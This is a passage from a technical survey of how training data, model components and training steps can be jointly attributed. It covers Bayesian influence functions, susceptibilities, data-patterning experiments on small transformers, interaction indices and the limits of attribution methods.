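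Eichin and colleagues separately scored the effect of AdamW's running average of earlier gradients. This effect kept changing sign from one checkpoint to the next, and they suggest that it may be one source of the short-term ups and downs in the loss. However, the checkpoints are too far apart for the sign changes to show what happened from one original step to the next. The scores for the fresh batch also leave out the effect that its gradient would have had on later updates.

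The joint view adds little about EuroLLM's training data. Eichin and colleagues summed over the examples to save computation, so the published results compare layers and checkpoints but do not identify influential texts. Even scores for individual texts would have been for the fresh batch, which may not contain anything the model originally learned from.

No other group appears to have replicated either case study yet. For EuroLLM, repeating the simulated updates with several batches would show how stable the shift is. Testing the proposed explanation would require an intervention, such as resuming training from checkpoints on either side of step 60,000 with the attention layers frozen. If attention becomes more important, freezing it should slow learning more from the later checkpoint than from the earlier one.

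## Measuring how components respond to small changes in the data

The influence tensor divides up an actual training run. A second theoretical approach measures how the many possible models close to a trained one would change if the data changed slightly. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter values produce the same outputs.

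If we train the two-parameter model f(x) = a·b·x on examples A and B until the loss stops falling, every pair of values with a·b = 0.5 fits equally well, so the best solutions form a curve rather than a point. The loss is flat along that curve, so the classical influence function needs damping.

Singular learning theory replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameter values, called the Bayesian posterior, which gives higher probability to values with lower loss.

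### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function measures how the average of some quantity f over this distribution changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i and cᵢ its weight, which is normally 1. The probability of θ is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−Σᵢ cᵢℓᵢ(θ)),

where the prior is the probability of θ before any data. The derivation has three stages:

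1. The average of f is the integral of f times this expression, divided by the integral of the expression alone.
2. Differentiating the first integral with respect to cᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ, which contributes −E[f·ℓᵢ]. Differentiating the second contributes E[f]·E[ℓᵢ].
3. The sum of the two is −Cov(ℓᵢ, f), minus the covariance between the example's loss and the measured quantity.

Suppose f is the loss on a test question, and models that do well on example i also tend to do well on the question. The covariance between the two losses is then positive. Giving example i more weight makes the models that do well on it more probable, which lowers the average loss on the question, so a negative influence means that the example helps.

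In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) use this formula to track how influence changes during training. Sampling from the whole distribution is infeasible for a neural network, so they sample only around a checkpoint. Starting from its parameters, they repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the parameters slightly back towards the checkpoint. They record the loss on every example as they sample and compute the covariances from these losses.

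For the two identical training examples from the section on retraining, θ is normally distributed with mean 0.952 and variance 1/2.1. The covariance between one copy's loss and θ is −0.023, so the influence is 0.023, the same as in the classical formula. The Bayesian version therefore also fails to show that deleting both copies would reduce the answer to zero.

The pull towards the checkpoint also has the drawback of shrinking the influence. A pull of strength γ adds γ to the curvature, so the influence becomes 0.048/(2.1 + γ), and setting γ to 2.1 would halve it. γ has the same effect as the damping constant in the classical formula, and the researcher likewise chooses its value.

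### Influence during a phase transition

In this theory, a phase is a region of parameter values whose models solve the task in a similar way. As the amount of data grows, the distribution can shift abruptly from a simple phase with higher loss to a more complex one with lower loss. Lee and colleagues use this as an idealised picture of how a network learns in stages.

During such a shift, both phases have substantial probability. The law of total covariance then splits the covariance between the losses on examples i and j into two terms:

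Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the phases + p(1 − p) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ.

Here p is the probability of one phase, and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the two phases' mean losses on examples i and j. Suppose the covariance within each phase is 0.1, and moving from one phase to the other raises the mean loss on i by 2 and lowers it on j by 1.

| Probability of the larger phase | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | Influence |
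|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Giving example i more weight improves performance on j while one phase dominates, but worsens it once the smaller phase has more than about 5% of the probability. The effect is largest when the two phases are equally probable, where the extra weight favours the phase that does worse on j. It is also largest for the examples on which the phases differ most, so a peak in influence could show which examples characterise a transition.

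However, if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong, local samples may never reach the second phase, and the estimate would then omit the between-phase term.

### A test on a small hierarchy

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a dataset of eight living things, each with a list of features. They trained a two-layer linear network, which learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At successive points in training, they measured the dog example's influence on the others by using the Bayesian formula, by using a formula derived for linear networks, and by retraining without the dog.

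All three gave similar curves. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but made this harder later, when it was separating mammals from birds. The curves peaked when the network's internal representations of the two groups moved apart.

They then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, with start points 200 passes apart. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. This is direct evidence that one example can have opposite effects at different times. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

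The evidence for the Bayesian method itself is weaker. Lee and colleagues chose the sampling settings whose results correlated best with retraining, so part of the agreement comes from that choice. The classical influence function with damping produced the same kind of changes when they computed it at successive checkpoints. The formula for linear networks comes from the equations of gradient descent and does not involve competition between two phases. The experiment therefore confirms that influence changes sign but does not show that the two-phase mechanism causes this.

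### Influence at different times in language models

Lee and colleagues studied Pythia-14M by grouping tokens into classes, such as word endings, brackets and induction patterns (pairs of tokens that repeat an earlier pair), and averaging the influence between classes at several checkpoints. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere. The influence among induction tokens grew from step 128 until about step 30,000 and then declined.

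They see this as matching the timing that Tigges and colleagues found for induction heads. But step 128 is only about 0.27 billion tokens into training, and those heads appeared after 2 billion. The earliest change in influence probably reflects something simpler than an induction head. In a separate training run with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the rise in influence could not have been used to predict theirs.

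A further experiment addressed a question that Mechanistic Data Attribution left open, which is whether the same kind of data matters more at some steps than at others. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters several times, with the same starting parameters and the same data order. In each run they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps:

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
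|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| Step 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 | Earlier formation |

The heads formed at about step 7,000 without extra weight and at about step 5,000 with the best-timed intervention. Surprisingly, more practice at copying could delay copying, which suggests that the network first has to learn something else.

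The Bayesian influence among induction tokens in the unmodified run predicted this order, since it became steadily more favourable over the same period, but almost any quantity that changes steadily during the first 5,500 steps would have predicted it too. The experiment also used only one set of starting parameters, so it doesn't show how much the delays vary between seeds.

### The susceptibility of a component

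Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the same reasoning to parts of the network. For a component C, they hold all the other parameters at their trained values θ* and let only the component's parameters vary. The measured quantity is how much this raises the loss:

φ(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ*).

Next, they imagine replacing a small share h of the training data with data of another kind, such as legal text. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by a constant nβ that sets how strongly the distribution favours low losses. By the same derivation as before, it equals

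χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the other kind of data. Replacing L′ with the loss on one token in its context gives a score for that token. The Bayesian influence function is a special case in which the measured quantity is the loss on a test example rather than a property of a component.

Suppose that a component has a single parameter v, the average loss is ½v² and nβ is 1. Then v varies around zero with a variance of 1, and φ averages 0.5. Mixing in a share h of a token whose loss is gv + 1.5v² raises the curvature of the loss from 1 to 1 + 2h. This keeps v closer to zero, so the average of φ falls by about h. The susceptibility in this example is therefore −1, and it depends only on the curvature, not on the slope g. Most data attribution methods do depend on slopes, because they multiply gradients.

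Baker and colleagues interpret a negative score as "expression", meaning that the component helps predict the token, and a positive score as "suppression", meaning that it works against the prediction. However, a positive score may mean merely that the component matters less for this token than for the average one. For example, in the one-parameter case, a token whose loss does not depend on v has a susceptibility of +0.5.

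### Joining data, components and checkpoints

The scores for many kinds of data and many components form a response matrix. A small invented example has two attention heads and two kinds of data:

| | More code | More legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Head 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each row of the matrix shows which data a head responds to, and each column shows which heads respond to a kind of data. Measuring the matrix at successive checkpoints shows how these responses change during training.

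Baker and colleagues computed such a matrix for a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They scored 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen text collections, including patents, emails and computer code. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads whose scores vary together most.

In both layers, the strongest combination included all the heads about equally. It separated word endings from word beginnings and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second-strongest combination accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads that earlier work had identified as part of the induction circuit from all the other heads.

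This share of the variance is small but probably not noise, because the same split appeared in four models trained from different seeds. Different heads formed the circuit in each model. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so if all were equally likely, a layer would match by chance once in 127 times.

To join all three perspectives, Baker and colleagues measured each head's response to each text collection at 29 checkpoints and analysed all the results together. Three combinations accounted for 98% of the variance. One separated the second-layer heads that predict common phrases, and another gave large weights to the two induction heads. These results broadly agree with those from the end of training, which suggests that the grouping is not specific to one checkpoint.

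*Embryology of a Language Model* maps the same model's token scores at four checkpoints. Each point is a token in its context, and tokens that produce a similar pattern of responses across the 16 heads lie close together. At step 900, the kinds of token were mostly mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming, induction tokens moved apart from word endings, and the share of their variance along the second combination rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

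The maps also revealed a separate group that nobody had reported in this model, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. Wang and colleagues call it the spacing fin, and a space's position in it depended on how many spaces came before. The model apparently learned to count spaces, but Wang and colleagues cannot explain how. This ability may be so prominent because the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and so produced many separate spaces. The mapping method can distort distances, so the shape of the map is weaker evidence than the grouping.

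There is some evidence from slightly larger models. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that Gordon and colleagues found that half of the clusters of susceptibilities in Pythia-14M matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. This is encouraging because the two methods are so different, but the other half could be either new structure or noise.

### The lack of agreement with ablation

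Baker and colleagues compared a head's score on each token with the rise in loss when they ablated the head. The correlation was negligible for the heads and text collections they show. The scores were also almost unrelated to how strongly a head's output directly raises or lowers a token's probability.

They treat the low correlation as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It is equally a reason for caution, because the usual tests of a head's function don't support the labels "expression" and "suppression". As an internal check, averaging the token scores reproduced the scores for whole collections with a correlation of 0.96, which supports the calculation but not the interpretation.

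Ablation measures the effect of moving the model far from its trained state, while susceptibility describes small movements around that state. A head could matter greatly to a prediction even if the loss curves no more than average with respect to that head's weights. The case for susceptibilities therefore depends mainly on how well they group heads into known circuits and whether they can predict the results of training.

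### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet test the second of these with an approach they call patterning, which calculates the change in data needed to produce a desired change in the measured quantities. If χ is the response matrix, a small change dh in the data mixture changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ·dh. They set dμ to the desired change, solve for dh, and take the smallest solution. In the invented table, adding half a unit of code and removing half a unit of legal text lowers the value for head 1 by 1 and leaves head 2 unchanged.

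For the induction circuit, the solution is to change the weight of the tokens that the second combination links to it. These tokens were identified in a trained model and given a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and four new models were trained with each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

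These results agree with those of HAPAX, which used a simple rule to remove the loss on repeated text. The experiment shows that susceptibilities select suitable data, but a similar rule might have worked as well here, so it doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed. The method also requires a model that already contains the desired structure, because the researchers have to measure that structure's response.

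The second experiment is harder to reduce to a simple rule. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Testing the networks on the missing strings showed which rule each had learned.

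Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient to influence the choice. It measures how tightly a solution constrains the parameters. The coefficient is λ if halving the permitted excess loss shrinks the volume of acceptable parameter values by a factor of 2^λ. In the two-parameter model, the acceptable values form a strip around the curve a·b = 0.5, and λ is 0.5. With a single best point, λ would be 1. When two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian distribution gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient.

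Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the coefficient of each solution, then generated more strings of the two most informative kinds. They trained 100 networks on each dataset. Accuracy on the missing strings is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that counts:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
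| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra strings that are almost equal in count | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted the networks in the intended direction, and the first led all 100 networks to count. This control is notable because both rules give the same answer on every added string.

The results supported the explanation less well than the prediction. The almost nested strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, as planned. The almost equal strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method based on small changes.

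### How far the Bayesian picture applies

All these results assume that a distribution over models can stand in for gradient descent, which produces one model at a time. Lee and colleagues say the link between the two is the main theoretical gap, and Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis.

The bracket experiment gives reason to doubt that the correspondence is close. In theory, the odds of one solution over another with equal loss are roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 would make one solution 10,000 times as probable as the other. Yet training on the original dataset produced both kinds of network. Unless the two coefficients are very close, the theory predicts the direction of a change better than the proportions.

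Like the classical formula, the local version of the theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is false early in training. The sampler still produces numbers for early checkpoints, but they depend more on the pull towards the checkpoint. In Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues found that results differed little across the settings they tried, but these covered only a twofold range for the pull and a fourfold range for nβ. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

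Most of the evidence also comes from transformers with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal the structure of larger models. They estimate that scoring every attention head at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. Scoring 29 checkpoints of the larger model would cost $145,000, although they expect to reduce the cost. All four papers have authors at the research organisation Timaeus, so independent replication would be particularly valuable.

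### Possible models and one actual run

The exact decomposition and the susceptibilities both connect data, components and time, but they can score the same example differently. The decomposition gives no credit to a text the network never saw, but the susceptibility for that text may be large, because it measures how the network would respond if the text were added to the data. The decomposition's scores add up to the model's output, while susceptibilities are rates of change and don't have to add up to any total.

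Susceptibilities also depend only on the checkpoint and the chosen data, not on how training reached that checkpoint. Two runs that reached identical parameters through different examples would have the same susceptibilities but different influence tensors. A response matrix at step 9,000 can show that induction heads are sensitive to repeated text at that step, but not that repeated text created them. The evidence that it did comes from the experiments in which researchers reweighted the data and retrained the model.

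## What a unified treatment would have to measure

Researchers who delete training examples, freeze layers or skip training steps all change the inputs to the same process. Let F(D, C, S) be a model's behaviour on a test question after training on the examples in D, when only the components in C may learn and only the steps in S take place. Components outside C keep their starting values. Each kind of attribution measures how F changes when one set changes and the other two stay complete. A unified treatment also has to measure how F changes when two or more sets change together.

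Ablation instead changes which components may act after training. The difference between freezing a component during training and resetting it afterwards matters once training has more than one step. If we freeze b at 0.5 and train the two-parameter model for two steps, its output at x = 1 is 0.3594. If we let both parameters learn and then reset b to 0.5, the output is 0.3467, because the changes in b affected how a learned. A complete statement therefore needs a fourth set, for the components that may act.

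### Interaction between an example and a component

The interaction between two perspectives is a difference of differences. For example A and parameter b, it is the effect of leaving out A when b may learn, minus the same effect when b stays frozen:

| Steps | Parameters that learn | Output with A and B | Output without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0.3906 | 0.1914 | 0.1992 |
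| 1 | a only | 0.3125 | 0.2188 | 0.0938 |
| 2 | a and b | 0.4807 | 0.1565 | 0.3242 |
| 2 | a only | 0.3594 | 0.1914 | 0.1680 |

After one step the interaction is 0.1992 − 0.0938, or 0.1055 before rounding, so slightly more than half of A's effect depends on b being trainable. After two steps it is about 0.156. The increase of about 0.05 is a three-way interaction between the example, the parameter and the extra step.

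A has an effect of 0.0938 through each parameter alone, and a further 0.0117 that arises only when both learn. A's interaction with b includes all of that further part, which brings it to 0.1055, and by symmetry the interaction with a is the same. The two interactions sum to 0.2109, which is more than A's whole effect, so 0.1055 can't be read as the share of that effect that passes through b.

The exact account by Eichin and colleagues also gives A a score of 0.1055 through b, but only by coincidence, because A moves each parameter three times as far as B, in the opposite direction. Changing the learning rate would not break the match, since it scales both movements equally. For B in the same model, the interaction is −0.0508 and the score is −0.0352. If B's target were 0.25, B would not move the parameters, and A would have an interaction of 0.1289 and a score of 0.1113.

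The same design could help show whether the samples that Chen and colleagues deleted in their tests of Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA) affected in-context learning through the induction heads or through other components. Researchers could repeat the deletion with the induction heads frozen, along with every other head that could take over their role. If deleting the samples still affected in-context learning, the samples must have acted at least partly through the rest of the network.

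### What the scores have to specify

The size of an interaction depends on which behaviour the researcher measures and on what scale. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.625 adds 0.0625 to the output when b is 0.5 and 0.0781 when b is 0.625, but it multiplies the output by 1.25 in both cases. The parameters therefore interact on a linear scale but not on a logarithmic one. Existing methods also explain different quantities, with COAR using the margin between classes, Loss Change Allocation (LCA) the loss, and MDA a measure of a head's function. A unified treatment needs one target quantity for all three perspectives.

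It also needs to state whether a score is a share of what happened or a prediction of what an intervention would change. Either can be useful, but a table that mixed them would have no consistent meaning. If the scores are shares, the researcher should report how much interaction went into them, because the exact account splits the interaction between A and B equally and the finished scores don't show this.

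The components have to include activations and circuits as well as parameters. Parameters are convenient because training changes them directly, but circuit researchers describe what heads output and how they pass information to each other. An activation depends on the parameters of every earlier layer, so adding up one head's parameter scores does not give a score for its activation.

Finally, the treatment has to account for variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that attribution results for features, data and components can all change with the random seed. Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they combine more runs. If each run has an independent random error of variance σ², the difference between two runs has variance 2σ², and an interaction, which is a difference between two such differences, has variance 4σ². Measuring an interaction as precisely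 as a single effect therefore takes four times as many runs in total, because it needs twice as many conditions and twice as many runs of each. Using the same seed in all four conditions may reduce the noise, but the result then applies only to that seed.

Components are also hard to match between runs, because different heads can take on the same role. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) may help. It proposes an algorithm for detecting whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models.

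### The number of experiments

With n factors that can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible experiments. Two examples, two parameters and two steps make six factors, which gives 64 experiments. For 10,000 examples, 100 attention heads and 10 periods of training, the number of experiments has more than 3,000 digits.

Removing at most one example, one head and one period at a time still takes 10,001 × 101 × 11 = 11,111,111 training runs. If we ablate the heads after training instead of freezing them, we need only 110,011 runs, because we can try every ablation on the same trained model. Ablation is therefore more practical, although it measures something different from freezing.

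Searching only for strong interactions takes less computation than listing every possible one. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with s·d·n, where s is the number of strong interactions and d is the largest number of factors in any of them. Listing every possible interaction takes computation that grows at least as fast as nᵈ. With 100 input features, SPEX needs about 20,000 model evaluations to find interactions of up to five features, and *ProxySPEX* reports equally accurate results with about a tenth as many.

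*ProxySPEX* needs fewer model runs because, when several features interact strongly in a language model, smaller groups of those features usually do too. Butler and colleagues tested this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions, and on average more than 80% of the remaining groups were also among the strongest.

A natural extension would be to search over training examples and attention heads together, but interactions between the two may not follow the same pattern. If the factors include training data, 2,000 evaluations may also require 2,000 training runs. Strong effects may also not be rare enough. Chen and colleagues found that in Pythia-14M, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence on an induction head, so at least half came from the other 90%.

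### Choosing an interaction index

The interaction between two factors can vary with what else is present. After one step, the interaction between A and b is 0.0938 if a stays frozen, 0.1289 if a learns and B is absent, and 0.1055 if a learns and B is present. An interaction index combines these values into one score.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, compare two such indices. Both average the difference of differences over possible contexts, but with different weights:

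- The Shapley interaction index gives A and b a score of 0.1035. It equals the Shapley value of A when b always learns, minus its value when b never does. The scores for single factors and pairs need not add up to the total change.
- The Shapley–Taylor index gives them 0.1016. Its scores do add up to the total, but if the researcher stops at pairs, the scores for pairs also absorb the interactions of larger groups.

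*Faith-Shap* (2022) proposes a third index, which takes its scores from the polynomial that best fits the model's outputs. Each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of conditions (*SHAP-IQ*, 2023), so the mathematics does not determine which to use. A researcher interested in interventions has reason to prefer the Shapley interaction index, because it is an average of measurable differences. The Shapley–Taylor index is more suitable for dividing up a total.

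Applied to the two-parameter model, the Shapley–Taylor index gives every single factor a score of zero, because an example has no effect unless some parameter may learn, and a parameter does not move without an example. The whole change of 0.1406 comes from pairs:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| A with a, and A with b | 0.1016 each |
| B with a, and B with b | −0.0339 each |
| A with B | −0.0039 |
| a with b | 0.0091 |

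If the baseline is no data and no learning, neither data nor components make a separate contribution. Researchers get the usual separate scores only because they hold one fixed at its full value while scoring the other.

These indices can include training steps, but they then average over runs that few people would want to explain, such as one with the last thousand steps and none of the earlier ones. Calculating them exactly also takes exponential time, so Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling the orders in which factors are added, or selecting promising factors first.

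### How far the impossibility theorems extend

A model with a single feature shows the main idea of the theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for input features. A method that is complete and linear scores that feature as the output f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs. Changing the model far from x changes that average, and so the score, without affecting how the model behaves near x. The feature can therefore have the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it.

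The proof assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside the region of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, using ten seeds per dataset. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better.

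The result probably carries over to activations, because an activation is an input to the network's later layers. Methods that add up gradients between an activation's corrupted and clean values work much like Integrated Gradients, with the corrupted value as the baseline.

The extension to training data is less clear. We could treat an example's weight as a continuous feature with a baseline of zero, but then the function to explain would be the training process. The theorem would apply only if training could produce almost any relationship between the weights and the output, which nobody has shown. The same holds for the learning rate at each step. Deleting an example or skipping a step is an on-or-off choice, which the theorem does not cover. The same kind of failure still occurs there, as with the example that had a negative score under AdamW but made no difference when removed.

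Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times. This is good advice for components, where a query is one run of the network, but for data and training steps, each query is a new training run.

A second result concerns variation between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair). One model may rely more on the first of two similar features while an equally good model relies more on the second, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either leave the pair tied or be wrong about one of the models.

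This argument applies readily to attention heads that can swap roles between seeds. It may also apply to near-duplicate training examples, since either copy could come first if the data order changes. Averaging over runs would make the copies' scores stable but would hide which copy mattered in a particular run.

### When several explanations fit

A further difficulty is that more than one circuit may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

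They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, with 159 different placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so richer behaviour seems to rule out some interpretations. But in a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

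Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not represent language models, and that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour or helps control it. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Training data has a similar problem. If two examples are identical, either can belong to the smallest set of examples behind an answer, so that set is not unique. The same is true of training steps in the two-parameter model, where skipping either of two steps gives the same result. However, a specified deletion has only one effect once the seed is fixed. Non-uniqueness is therefore a problem mainly for claims that a particular set of heads, examples or steps is *the* explanation, and much less for measured effects.

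Combining evidence about components and data might narrow the choice between circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. If deleting the data that taught the behaviour weakened only one of two such circuits, that would be some reason to prefer the weakened one.

### Tests with known answers

A score for how much a training example affects behaviour through a particular component has to be tested on cases where the right answer for that pair is known. *DATE-LM* tests only data attribution, and the benchmark of transformers compiled from known programs tests only component methods, so neither provides such cases. Combining the two is not straightforward, because a compiler sets the weights of the compiled transformers and no training example is responsible for them.

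Planting a feature, as Shah and colleagues did with the blue square, comes closer, but it determines only which images are responsible. Researchers could also determine which component is responsible by updating only one layer when training on those images. The images could then change the other layers only indirectly, through their effect on later training.

For small networks, researchers could also run every experiment. Eight groups of examples, five layers and three periods of training make 16 factors, and testing every combination would take 65,536 runs. At ten seconds per run, one processor would need about eight days. The results would give every counterfactual interaction among these factors for one seed. They could not show whether an additive decomposition assigns the right share to a factor, because no experiment measures a share.

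### The main methods compared

ExPLAIND is the only method in the table that scores examples, parameters and steps together, but it divides up their interactions. *ProxySPEX* shows interactions, but only within one perspective at a time. MDA and susceptibilities score pairs of data and components while holding the other parameters fixed, so they miss effects that depend on several components learning together.

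| Method | What receives a score | Meaning of a score | Interactions between perspectives | Runs covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Examples | Counterfactual | None | Average over many | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| MAGIC | Examples | Counterfactual | None | One fixed seed | Three to five training runs per test example |
| COAR | Components | Counterfactual | None | One trained model | 50,000 or more random ablations |
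| *ProxySPEX* | Examples or heads, separately | Counterfactual | None | One trained model, for heads | Thousands of evaluations |
| TracIn | Examples, summed over checkpoints | Share | Divided up | One | Gradients at each checkpoint |
| LCA | Parameters at each step | Share | Divided up | One | Several full gradients per step |
| MDA | Examples, for a chosen head | Local counterfactual | Single pairs | Mainly one setup, with some seed checks | 80 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model |
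| ExPLAIND | Examples, parameters and steps | Share | Divided up | One | Up to several times the cost of training |
| Susceptibilities | Kinds of data and components, at each checkpoint | Rate of change | Single pairs | Models near one checkpoint | About $5,000 per checkpoint for 1.4 billion parameters |
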